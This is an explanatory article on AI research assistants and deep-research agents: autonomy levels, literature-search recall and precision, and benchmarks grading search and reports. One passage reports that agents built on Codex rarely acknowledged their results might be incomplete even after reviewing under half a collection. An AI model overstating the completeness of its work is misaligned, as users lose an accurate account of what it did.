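# AI research assistants and deep-research agents: what scientific work they can do, and how far they are from autonomous research

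## What AI research assistants are, and what autonomous research would require

AI research assistants use large language models to do parts of scientific work. Some find relevant papers, while others write cited reports, read figures, run analyses, propose hypotheses or produce whole manuscripts. Nearly all start from a question or topic that a person supplies. In autonomous research, the system rather than a person would choose the approach, judge the evidence and decide when the question has been answered. How close current systems are to this depends on which part of research one considers and who made the decisions along the way.

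### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of a word, and for any passage it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Training runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Yu (2026), in *Deep Research of Deep Research*, gives the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

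L(θ) = −Σ log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's internal numbers, x₁ to xₜ are the tokens so far, and the sum runs over the positions in the text. A position adds a lot to the loss if the model gave the actual next token a low probability, and almost nothing if the probability was high. The formula does not measure whether the text is true. Later stages of training push models towards correct and useful answers, but a model can still produce a fluent reference to a paper that does not exist.

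A model only returns text. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. In Yu's description, the user submits a query, and software passes it to the model. If the model's output contains a request for a tool, such as a search of a paper database, the software runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and calls the model again to continue it. This repeats until a stopping condition is met, and then the user gets the answer.

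The software around the model is commonly called the scaffold or harness. It builds the prompts, calls the tools and keeps track of what has happened. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the equation "agentic LLM = LLM + harness". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent therefore always tests the scaffold and the model together. The same model may do noticeably better or worse in a different scaffold.

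Almost every research assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software fetches documents relevant to the question and gives the model passages from them to use in its answer. The simplest version does this once, but an agent can do it many times, changing its search terms as it reads. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Auto-Research* that retrieval reduces fabrication, because the evidence is in the text the model receives, but does not ensure that the sources are correct, that they are the right versions, or that the answer represents them faithfully.

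### Five kinds of system

The systems differ most usefully in what the user hands over and what comes back.

| Kind of system | The user hands over | The user gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Literature-retrieval agent | A question, or a description of the papers needed | A ranked list of papers |
| Deep-research system | A question, sometimes with limits on which sources to use | A long report with citations |
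| Multimodal assistant | A figure, scan or video, usually with a question about it | A reading of the image, in text |
| Hypothesis generator | A research goal and some background | Ranked hypotheses, sometimes with experiments to test them |
| End-to-end system | A topic, and sometimes starting code, data or an earlier paper | A finished manuscript with the code and results behind it |

These categories overlap. A deep-research system searches the literature before it writes, and an end-to-end system generates hypotheses in the course of producing a paper. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) treats assistants and agents as points on a continuum of autonomy and notes that several products he lists as assistants, including ChatGPT's deep research, already do some of an agent's work.

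The systems in the last row of the table also vary a lot. *The AI Scientist*, an end-to-end system from Sakana AI, made its experiments by editing code in a template. Its second version dropped the template. A third system, *Jr. AI Scientist*, starts from an existing paper and extends it, according to the summary in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026). All three write papers, but they start with very different amounts of human thinking.

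Attempts to automate research predate language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces them through his own group's robot Adam, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran experiments to test them and revised them; the main papers on Adam date from 2004 and 2009. Among systems built on language models, tools for literature search and scientific question answering came first, before 2024. Public chatbots began to accept images in 2023. *The AI Scientist* followed in 2024. Google announced its deep-research system on 11 December 2024 (Citron, 2024, *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*), and OpenAI announced a rival on 2 February 2025 (*Introducing deep research*). Two well-known hypothesis generators, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, date from 2025, with journal papers in 2026. Since February 2026, OpenAI has let deep-research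 users restrict a search to trusted sites and interrupt a run to redirect it.

### The stages of a research project

Kong and colleagues divide research into eight stages, grouped into four phases. Creation covers idea generation, literature review, coding and experiments, and tables and figures. Writing is a separate phase because, in their view, organising evidence into an argument takes different abilities from producing the evidence. Validation covers peer review, then rebuttal and revision. Dissemination turns the paper into formats such as posters, slides and videos. Their survey draws on work from 2023 to the first half of 2026, mostly in computer science and machine learning, and leaves out closed systems with too little public detail to assess. "Experiment" therefore usually means running code, and the scheme fits laboratory sciences such as chemistry less well.

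A hypothetical example shows what happens at each stage. Suppose an epidemiologist has a city's ambulance records from five summers and a satellite map of its trees, and wants to know whether shade reduces emergency calls on hot days.

At the idea stage, somebody has to decide that this question deserves a year of work and that the related question about air conditioning does not. The literature search then turns up a study of another city that found a clear effect, and somebody has to judge whether that makes the project redundant or a worthwhile replication. Somebody also has to decide when to stop searching, since there are relevant papers in urban forestry, emergency medicine and climate research, and papers in each field rarely cite the others.

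Her experiment is a statistical analysis that requires many decisions. She has to define a hot day and, because leafy streets in her city tend to be richer, find a way to separate the effect of shade from that of income. If the first run finds no effect, shade may not matter, or the ambulance service may log the nearest road junction instead of the patient's address, which would blur a real effect. Whoever chooses between these explanations also decides whether to end the project or go back for better data.

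The later stages require more judgment than they appear to. The epidemiologist must choose between mapping raw call numbers, which makes crowded districts look alarming, and mapping adjusted rates, which hides how few calls some districts had. In the manuscript, she must decide whether to claim that shade reduces calls or only that it is associated with fewer calls. Peer reviewers then judge whether the income adjustment is convincing. If one of them asks for a sixth summer of data, she must either add it and return to the analysis or argue that five are enough. Kong and colleagues stress such returns to earlier stages because an early error can affect every later one. When the city's press office wants a headline, someone must decide whether to keep the uncertainty in it.

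Systems now exist for each of these stages, but a system can do the work while a person makes the decisions. For example, an agent can run forty versions of the analysis overnight, and the epidemiologist can decide the next morning which of them answers her question.

### Who makes the decisions

*Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, defines an autonomous research agent as a system driven by a language model that carries out at least one stage of research with enough latitude that "the system, not a human, selects the next action within that stage". The definition covers agents that run a single stage as well as pipelines that go from idea to manuscript. It excludes single prompts where a person drives every step.

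An agent would meet this modest standard if it received the ambulance data and the shade hypothesis, picked its own statistical models, fixed its own bugs and returned an estimate. The epidemiologist would still have chosen the question and would still decide whether to believe the estimate, so a project can use an autonomous research agent without the research as a whole being autonomous.

To separate such cases, Ding and colleagues look at five things:

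- initiative: who selects the problem or the next action
- judgment: who decides whether a result is new and valid, and whether the evidence is enough
- execution: whether the system runs tools and experiments without approval at each step
- iteration: whether it revises its hypotheses in response to results
- accountability: whether its makers disclose the records, settings and human interventions behind a run

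They derive six levels from these. An L0 system only assists, and an L1 system can search and write code while a person directs it. An L2 system completes one bounded stage alone, and an L3 system chains several. An L4 system feeds its results back into the next step. L5 is open-ended research, which they treat as an aspiration.

Ding and colleagues also split L4 into mechanical loops, where the system's own score triggers the next step, and validated loops, where something outside the system does, such as a physical measurement. This is probably the most useful distinction in the scheme, because an internal score can rise without the hypothesis getting any closer to the truth. CAMEO, a materials-science platform older than language-model agents, counts as validated because each measurement determines the next experiment. The newer ChatBattery ends with a real laboratory synthesis, but they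 place it at L3 because the synthesis only confirms the final candidate and doesn't affect any earlier step.

The levels are coarse, as their makers admit. When a second person relabelled ten of the systems using only abstracts, the new autonomy levels matched the original ones half the time. The sample is also small and narrow. The search found 125 distinct works, of which 35 met the definition and 26 were read in full. Those 26 include 24 working systems, 19 from AI and machine-learning research and five from neighbouring fields, included for contrast, such as CAMEO and ChatBattery. Ding and colleagues deliberately centred the survey on AI research because outsiders can inspect the code there.

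The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. King's scale has six levels too, but a closed loop within a question that people have fixed is level 3 on his scale and would be L4 on Ding and colleagues'. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on building an AI model, uses yet another scale. Its main contributors rated their own work task by task. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4, while designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms was around level 2. A single rating for the whole project would have hidden this difference.

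King also separates autonomy from capability. A system at his level 3 might make an important discovery, while one at level 5 might produce trivial or incorrect work. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of a protein from its sequence, is extremely capable but has no scientific autonomy, since people set its problem, its inputs and its measure of success. Yet according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score on those shows that a system can do a task, but not how much help it had in choosing it.

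For the shade project to be autonomous research, a system would have to choose a way to separate shade from income, notice the problem with the addresses, and correctly judge when to stop. King wrote in August 2026 that no existing system matches the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate scientist, and that current systems rarely decide for themselves which problems are important.

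An experiment published the following month came closer to autonomous research, at least in theoretical fields. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a scope, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and estimated that checking everything would take them months. In the terms above, the agents showed execution and, within their scope, initiative. Whether they showed judgment is unsettled, because although other agents reviewed each result and a computer checked some of the proofs, for much of the output no person had yet decided whether it was correct, new or useful.

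### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a set of tasks with fixed rules for scoring the answers. A benchmark for work like the shade project might contain a hundred datasets, each with a question whose answer the testers already know.

Many research outputs have no single right answer, so testers grade them with a rubric, a list of criteria. One criterion might give credit for adjusting for income, and another for reporting how many calls each district had. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, Japan and the European Union. Its guide, *Best Practice* (2026), describes rubrics that evaluators develop with experts in the field, with explicit criteria for each scoring level.

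An LLM judge is a language model that grades output, usually by applying a rubric. It is fast and cheap, and the same guide recommends comparing its grades with human ones on a representative sample. According to Anthropic, research reports are harder to evaluate than code because experts may disagree about whether a report is comprehensive, and the sources it draws on keep changing.

A human baseline is the score people reach on the same task under stated conditions. Without one, it is hard to know whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. The conditions matter as much as the score, since an epidemiologist given an afternoon is a different baseline from one given a month and a statistician's help.

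A verifier is an automatic check that decides whether a result is correct, or how good it is. Software tests are verifiers, and so is Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Ding and colleagues argue that the successes easiest to trust pair a generator with a verifier, as in FunSearch, where a language model proposes programs and an evaluator runs and scores each one. They consider such checks strongest in the middle of the research process, where code runs or fails and predictions can be tested on data the system has not seen. The checks are weak at the idea stage, because a hypothesis concerns something nobody knows yet, and at review, where one language model often grades another. In the shade project, software could confirm that the analysis code reproduces the numbers in the manuscript, but somebody who knows the city would still have to judge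 whether the income adjustment was the right one.

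## Finding the relevant papers

A literature search can miss relevant papers or return irrelevant ones. Recall is the share of relevant papers that the search finds, and precision is the share of returned papers that are relevant. Suppose there are 40 relevant papers on shade and heat emergencies, and an agent returns 50 papers, 30 of them relevant. Its recall is 30/40, or 75%, and its precision is 30/50, or 60%.

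Benchmarks often combine precision and recall into one number. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 67% in this example. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of relevant papers returned divided by the number of papers that are relevant, returned or both. For the same search, that is 30 out of 60, or 50%.

A user can check a search's precision by reading the papers it returned, but recall is much harder to check because nobody has a list of the relevant papers it missed.

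### From a question to a list of papers

A literature-retrieval agent usually begins by rewriting the question into several queries. The epidemiologist might ask about tree shade and heat emergencies, while foresters write about canopy cover and emergency doctors about ambulance dispatches. *ScholarQuest* (2026), a benchmark for paper search, includes a prompt for generating exactly ten queries that stay close to the original intent but differ in terminology, method, setting or type of evidence. More queries retrieve more papers, but also more irrelevant ones, and they can drift from the question.

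Rewriting also matters because search tools have quirks. Asta, a family of research tools from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives agents access to a large collection of papers. According to *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026), Asta's paper search returned nothing for a query that began "Could you suggest research that investigates", but it returned full results for the topic alone, written as a noun phrase. Quotation marks and minus signs had no effect.

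In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested how an agent's queries affect whether it finds the right paper. They gave the agent 540 questions, each describing one hard-to-identify paper. When they told it to search with the whole question word for word, the right paper appeared in its results for 38% of the questions. This rose to 88% when the agent wrote its own short keyword queries, which took about twice as many searches but slightly fewer tokens overall. Its correct answers rose only from 17.8% to 24.6%, so most of the improvement in search was lost in later steps.

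The search itself uses keywords, embeddings or both. A standard keyword method, BM25, scores a document D for a query Q as follows:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) · f(q, D) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(q, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / L)]

The sum runs over the words q in the query. IDF(q) is larger for rarer words, f(q, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |D| is the document's length and L is the average length. The constant k₁ limits how much repetition helps, and b corrects for long documents. With Li and Zhao's setting of k₁ = 1.2, ten occurrences in a document of average length count only about twice as much as one. Keyword search takes little compute and works well for exact terms, such as the name of a gene, but it misses papers that use different words for the same idea.

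An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embedding search can therefore match "greenery" to "tree canopy". However, somebody has to compute embeddings for the whole collection in advance, and a passage that closely matches in meaning may not contain the specific term or number the user needs.

Software can merge ranked lists with reciprocal-rank fusion, which gives each paper 1/(60 + rank) points per list and adds up the points. A paper ranked tenth in two lists gets 0.0286 points, so it ranks above a paper that is first in one list and fortieth in the other, which gets 0.0264. Li and Zhao used this method to combine a keyword search over titles and abstracts with one over full texts.

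Following citations can find papers that no query would match. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a pipeline that read a starting paper in full and repeatedly expanded its bibliography had about ten times the recall of plain keyword searches. Plain keyword search is a weak baseline, though, and the method needs a good starting paper. The number of papers to check also grows quickly. If every paper cites 40 others, two steps produce up to 1,600 candidates.

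Re-ranking then puts the candidates in a better order. The first search must use little computation per paper because it covers millions of papers, but a re-ranker can use more on each of the top hundred or so, for example by having a model read the question and each candidate together. The order matters because agents, like people, look mostly at the top results. In Li and Zhao's keyword condition, the agent looked inside the right paper 53% of the time when it first appeared in the top five results, but only 21% of the time when it first appeared below rank 50. This correlation may not be causal, since harder questions may also produce worse rankings.

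Next the agent has to judge which candidates are relevant. *ScholarQuest*'s relevance filter uses only titles and abstracts, so it needs few tokens but cannot confirm a detail that appears only in the methods section. Reading full texts can confirm such details but uses many more tokens. Many agents can read full texts but do not use this ability well. For 277 of Li and Zhao's 540 questions, the right paper appeared in the search results, but the agent never looked inside it and gave a wrong answer. When they required the agent to look inside a candidate before searching again or answering, it made 27% more full-text lookups, mostly in the wrong papers, and accuracy stayed at 24.6%.

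Deciding when to stop is probably the weakest step, because the usual rules have little to do with completeness. The search agent in *Harness-1* (2026) is instructed to stop when its set of papers is "sufficient", but it can take at most 40 turns and keep at most 30 documents, and it must submit once its context (the text it can hold at once) is more than 90% full. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared the queries that several deep-research systems issued with the minimal set needed to find the information. OpenAI's system covered 66% of the necessary queries, Perplexity's 52% and Google's 47%. The study tested models from 2025, so newer systems may well search more thoroughly.

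### OpenScholar, PaperQA2 and Asta

Published systems combine these steps in different ways. OpenScholar (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024 preprint, later published in Nature) retrieves passages from papers and writes an answer that cites them. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) describes PaperQA2, which retrieves papers, ranks chunks of their text, summarises the chunks in light of the question, and attributes its answer to sources. Its developers tracked how many of the right sources remained after each stage, which is more informative than a final score because it shows where the system loses papers.

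Asta's Paper Finder is closer to a pure search tool. It runs as a coded pipeline in which a language model makes some of the decisions. Its main test is PaperFindingBench, a set of difficult search requests that is one of eleven benchmarks in the suite *AstaBench* (2025) introduced. The agents in that test use eight Asta tools, with a filter that hides papers published after a cutoff date. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* notes that the lists of papers citing a given paper still include later ones, so an agent that follows citations forward can see papers the filter should hide.

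A general agent can find more of the relevant papers than a specialised search agent. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven agents on finding up to 20 articles published before 2005 on how calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein, and compared the results with a set curated by experts. Averaged over five runs, GPT-5.5 found 38.9% of the expert set, while Edison QA3, a specialised literature-search agent, found 29.5%. The best of the seven agents missed about half of the set. The test covered one narrow topic and only old papers, so the ranking could easily differ in other searches.

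Another kind of test, *INSPIRE* (2026), gives an agent a description of a research problem without its solution and asks for earlier work that would help solve it. The answer key is the earlier work cited by a later paper that made progress on the problem. Across 476 computer-science problems, the best agent scored 0.284, where 1 means that its top ten results are the most useful papers in the ideal order. A low score doesn't prove that an agent chose badly, because another set of papers might have been just as useful. Ordinary reference lists are also imperfect answer keys because, as *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* documents, authors regularly cite papers that aren't about the topic.

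### Finding one paper, and finding all of them

In April 2026, Xiong, Luo and colleagues tested agents on two search tasks in *AutoResearchBench*. The benchmark has 1,000 questions about computer-science papers, and agents search more than three million preprints to answer them.

In the 600 "Deep Research" questions, the agent has to identify one paper from obscure clues or, for a tenth of the questions, report that no such paper exists. In one example, the clues are that an algorithm in the paper compares candidates using a shape with sides of length one, that the first three principal components of some learned vectors explain about a third of their variance, and that one author had an earlier preprint on a certain kind of point sequence. In the 400 "Wide Research" questions, the agent has to find every paper that meets a set of conditions. On average, nine papers meet them.

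The best model on Deep Research, Claude Opus 4.6, got 9.39% right. The best on Wide Research, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average IoU of 9.31%. For comparison, an agent that returned ten papers for a question with nine correct answers would have an IoU of 6% if one of its papers was correct and 12% if two were.

Leading models already scored above 80% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. AutoResearchBench is harder. Its annotators took clues from proofs, secondary experiments and figure captions, avoided dataset names and main claims, and paraphrased everything so that keywords would not match. Titles and abstracts therefore help very little. Each clue is also weak on its own, so the agent has to check several of them inside each candidate paper. On the wide questions, the agent also doesn't know how many papers qualify. GPT-5.4 stopped after an average of 3.7 turns. Claude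 Opus 4.6 continued for 27 turns but kept too many papers that broke one of the conditions, and it scored lower (6.56% against GPT-5.4's 8.12%).

When Xiong and colleagues replaced the full-text index with open-web search, the average accuracy of four models on the deep questions fell from 5.42% to 3.97%. Extra reasoning before each action did not reliably help.

Repeating the search helped more. According to the AutoResearchBench Team's project page, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, found the right answer to 6% of the deep questions in a single run, and to 24% in at least one of sixteen runs. On the wide questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's IoU rose from 6% to 13% when the best of sixteen runs was counted for each question. The sixteen-run figures are upper limits, since a user would have to know which run to believe. Xiong and colleagues infer that a single run on a deep question often misses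 a paper the agent could have found, whereas repeated runs on a wide question tend to miss the same papers. The second inference seems to conflict with their statement elsewhere that agents rarely fail by omitting relevant papers, since omission looks like a serious problem for the wide questions at least.

The 9% figures describe models from the spring of 2026 in a simple scaffold. A finished product, ChatGPT's deep research, found 11 of 50 (22%) on a random sample of the deep questions, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 35%. Li and Zhao's 24.6% in September, with GPT-5.6 Luna, isn't comparable with these results, although their 540 questions come from the same benchmark. They left out the questions with no answer, and their full-text index held only 7,703 papers, half of which were answers to questions in the benchmark.

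*MExAS* (Wolfson, 2026), a newer test of exhaustive search published on 30 November, gives higher scores. It had agents look for every relevant item in ten document collections from law, medicine, programming and fact-checking. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached an F1 of 64.4%, slightly below that of the imaginary shade search above. The gap between this score and the 9% on AutoResearchBench doesn't measure progress, because the two tests' collections differ too much. More worrying for users, agents built on OpenAI's Codex rarely acknowledged that their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of the collection.

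### What the user can change

Agents miss many papers for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested how many of the 102 articles known to contain the phrase "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe, five tools could find. In searches from July and August 2026, Codex found 42, ChatGPT's deep research 40, Gemini's deep research 16, Claude Code 15 and Claude's web version 7. Gemini's report counted 19 further articles without naming them. Together, the five tools found 57 of the 102.

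The researchers then ran Codex and Claude Code again with a university library login. Codex's total rose from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code's from 15 to 79. Most of the gain came from journals on the publisher Wiley's platform, where each agent got 53 of the 62 articles. Websites can also block agents from free articles. The American Meteorological Society's articles are free to read after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles before the login. The site let Codex in, and Codex found eight. Users should therefore give the agent the access a human researcher would have and ask it to list the sites that blocked it.

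Whether to search abstracts or full text depends on the question. A search for "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science, which searches titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which searches full texts. For the epidemiologist, an abstract search should find most studies whose main subject is shade and heat illness. It would probably miss a general heatwave study that adjusts for tree cover in one table, and that study might be the best evidence she could get.

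Agents also find recent articles more often than older ones. Before the login, the five tools together found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. This is partly because some older articles exist online only as scanned images, which a text search cannot read. The login removed the difference for Codex, but Claude Code still found only 39% of the articles from before 2000. A separate search limited to earlier decades is an easy precaution.

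The collection an agent searches also matters, especially for a question that crosses fields. An agent restricted to computer science preprints will not find the epidemiologist's medical studies, however well it searches. A longer prompt does not make up for a poor collection. In *No. 036*, Torres (2026) summarises a test by René Bekkers of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, who knew of 48 replications in research on charitable giving and asked fifteen AI tools to find them. The best, Google Scholar Labs, found about a third. All fifteen together found half, and adding explanations and examples to the prompt did not improve recall.

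### Estimating what a search missed

Most users do not have a list of 102 known articles to compare against. They can still estimate how many papers exist by running two searches and looking at the overlap, a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one search finds 30 relevant papers, another finds 24, and 18 papers are in both. The second search found 18 of the first search's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the relevant papers, then its 24 papers are 60% of the total, and the total is 40:

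N ≈ (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

The two searches found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different papers, so about four remain to be found. The counts should include only papers that the user has checked for relevance. The user also has to match duplicates, such as a preprint and its journal version, so that they count as one paper.

The estimate assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a paper found by one is no more likely than any other relevant paper to be found by the other. This is rarely true, because both searches find the prominent, recent, open-access papers and miss the ones behind the same paywall. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate of the total too low. If there are 20 more relevant papers that neither search can reach, the formula still gives 40 when the true number is 60.

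Al Kalbani and colleagues' results show how large this error can be. Codex found 42 articles and ChatGPT's deep research found 40. All five tools together found 57, so these two must have shared at least 25 (42 + 40 − 57). The formula then gives an estimate of at most 42 × 40 / 25, or about 67 articles, but there were actually 102. The two tools used the same underlying model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and ran into many of the same obstacles.

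The estimate can also be too high. If one search covers only forestry journals and the other only medical ones, few papers will appear in both, which inflates the estimate. Underestimates are more common with AI tools, so it is best to treat the result as a minimum and to make the second search as different as possible, for instance by having a librarian search a database instead of running the same agent again.

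### When people still have to screen

Missing half of the papers may not matter much for a first look at an unfamiliar topic. A systematic review, however, aims to find and assess every study that meets criteria fixed in advance, using a method that others can repeat. One missing trial can change its conclusion about a treatment.

Current tools miss relevant papers and give inconsistent results when a search is repeated. Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, compared four AI tools with a librarian's search. Requests in ordinary language often returned too few papers and overlapped little with the librarian's set. Formal queries with AND and OR worked better, but repeated runs still returned different papers. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of such tools, reports that Elicit, a widely used research assistant, had higher precision but lower recall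 than the searches in completed reviews, and that its results also varied between runs. Tay (2026), in *The Return of the Hit Count in academic AI search?*, considers it an open question whether AI search can ever be more than a supplement in such reviews.

AI is more promising for screening the retrieved papers for inclusion than for the search itself. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full text of all 102 articles and asked which ones discussed the Spanish plume in substance. All three tools picked out the 18 that did, but they also included between 40% and 79% of the 84 articles that mentioned it only in passing, so their precision was between 21% and 35%. As a first filter, the tools would have cut a person's reading from 102 articles to between 52 and 84 without losing any relevant ones. That is a modest saving on one small literature. On another topic, a reviewer would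 have to check a sample of the rejected papers by hand before assuming the same perfect recall.

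## Producing a literature report with a deep-research system

A deep-research system searches for relevant papers, reads them, weighs them against each other and writes up what they show, all in one run. Any paper its search misses will also be missing from the report, often without anything indicating that it was missed.

### From request to report

The system begins with a plan, usually an outline with questions under each heading. It searches for sources relevant to those questions, reads them, and changes the plan if it finds something the outline left out. Eventually it stops searching and writes the report.

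Deep-research systems differ mostly in when they can change the plan. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes earlier systems that alternate between searching and improving the outline, and others that keep a rough draft from early on and search for whatever it lacks. The team's own system, built at the Chinese technology company Meituan, replans before it starts reading in detail. The team also published the intermediate steps of one run, so readers can follow how the system handled a single question.

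The user wanted a review of research up to April 2024 on managing investment portfolios, covering classical theories, machine learning, methods that weigh several criteria, and optimisation and rebalancing. Planning agents each ran brief searches and proposed an outline, and another agent merged the proposals into a plan with 19 subsections. Each subsection had questions to answer, names it had to include and a few starting sources. The plan covered methods that forecast prices, but a critic agent then flagged that it left out "Deep Portfolio Theory", which is work on learning a portfolio's weights from data. Another agent added this to an existing subsection.

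The plan was fixed from that point. A separate research agent handled each subsection. It received the whole plan but none of the other sections, searched further, and wrote its part with citations. One agent had to find evidence for and against the capital asset pricing model, which ties a stock's expected return to its beta (how strongly it moves with the market). It reported a 1992 study by Fama and French, which found that beta alone did not explain average returns on US stocks between 1963 and 1990.

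The same study also belonged in the section on Fama and French's own three-factor model. An editing agent read the assembled draft, assigned the full account to that section, and told a second editor to shorten the other account and add a cross-reference. The finished report refers readers to "S1.5", but the intended heading no longer has that number. The report also lacked some material that the grading criteria required, including Treynor and CPPI (a portfolio-insurance strategy).

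Because the plan is fixed, a research agent can't revise it after finding halfway through that the question was badly framed.

### Keeping notes and dividing the work

A long search produces more text than a model can hold in its context, so the system has to leave something out. It may drop a detail before anyone knows that the detail matters. Suppose the system reads a heatwave study that covered only people over 65, and notes only that shade reduced ambulance calls. Without the age range, the system cannot later explain why a study of all ages found no effect.

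According to the LongCat Team's review of other systems, some keep a running summary and the most recent text word for word. Others save the original sources as files and reopen them when writing, or use helper agents that read the sources and return short notes with citations. In LongCat's design, the agent that read the sources also writes the section, so it doesn't need to rely on another agent's summary.

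The team simplified or removed one part of the system at a time to see which parts matter, testing each version on questions from two benchmarks. The full system averaged 63.9 out of 100, compared with 59.6 with simpler planning, 62.1 with a single agent doing all the research, and 63.3 without the editors. Planning mattered more than dividing up the research, although the differences are small and come from the developer's own tests.

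The scaffold as a whole made a bigger difference. An older LongCat model averaged 47.0 on three benchmarks when it worked as a single agent that searched and then wrote. The same model scored 58.1 in the multi-agent scaffold, and a newer model in that scaffold scored 62.1. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), another developer's report, found that a team of agents reduced the number of search tasks that earned no credit from about eight to four, out of only 41. Teams tend to use more computation than single agents, which may explain part of both gains.

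### Training a model to do research

Developers train models for this work partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the choices that led to good scores more likely. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at the same question. If four reports score 40, 50, 70 and 80, training raises the probability of the searches and sentences that led to the two reports above the average of 60 and lowers it for the two below.

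Reports have no answer key, so the grader usually needs a rubric. The LongCat Team notes that OpenAI said in 2025 that it had trained its deep-research system partly on open-ended tasks graded with rubrics. A later system, DR Tulu, changes its rubrics during training as the model finds new evidence.

Writing thousands of good questions and rubrics by hand would be slow, so the LongCat Team uses one method that generates a question and grading criteria from a published review article that supports them. Software then removes the article from the search results and checks whether other pages contain the required facts. Criteria that fail this check must be revised or dropped. The team runs its multi-agent system on the accepted questions and uses records of those runs as training data.

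A model trained in this way learns whatever the grader rewards. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) compared graders on research reports and found that LLM judges were more accurate than traditional reward models, which are trained to output a score. The judges still applied imprecise criteria and had limited knowledge. A grader that lacks knowledge of a field may reward a confidently stated mistake, and training would then make such mistakes more common.

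### How testers grade the reports

Du, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch Bench*, collected 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. They grade each report in two ways. For quality, an LLM judge scores the report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, with criteria and weights adapted to the task. It scores a reference report in the same way, and the result is

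score = 100 × S / (S + R)

where S is the new report's raw score and R is the reference's. A report as good as the reference gets 50. The references are reports that Google's Gemini system wrote in April 2025, so a score of 55 means a raw score about 22% above a Gemini report from that time. It does not mean that the report is 55% correct.

To check citations, software pairs each statement with the page it cites and judges whether the page supports the statement. This gives a count of supported citations and an accuracy rate, and different systems can lead on each. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes 2025 figures in which Gemini had 111 citations with 81% accuracy and Perplexity had 31 with 90%. Gemini provided far more evidence, but also more than 20 unsupported citations, compared with about three from Perplexity. Neither measure shows whether the cited page is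 correct.

*ResearchRubrics* uses criteria that people wrote for each of its 101 requests, 2,593 in all. Each criterion has a weight between −5 and +5, and negative weights penalise faults. The score for one request is

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / (sum of the positive wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight and mᵢ is 1 if the report fully meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 otherwise. One request concerns whether social media has done society more good than harm. Its criteria include covering at least five areas of society (+5), mentioning a policy response (+3) and making sweeping claims without citations (−4). If these were the only criteria, a report that covered five areas, mentioned no policy and made a few unsupported claims would score (5 + 0 − 2) / 8, or 37.5%.

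In 2025, Gemini's system scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. The most common failures involved implicit requirements, which a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as side effects in an account of a medical treatment. Systems also tended to list findings without working out what they implied together. Sharma and colleagues attribute 45–50% of failures to these two problems combined, although their chart puts implicit requirements alone at nearly half. Scores dropped by only three to six percentage points on requests that needed longer chains of reasoning, though Sharma and colleagues describe the drops as sharp.

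Most benchmarks use requests that experts or testers invented, but *DRACO* (2026) adapted real requests from users of Perplexity's system. A more important difference is how much each benchmark requires a report to contain. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares its results with earlier ones. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, a 2025 system, scored 85% for coverage on LiveResearchBench, 49% on DRBench Pro, 40% on DeepResearch Bench II and 23% on Super Research. These scores depend at least as much on the benchmarks' checklists as on the system.

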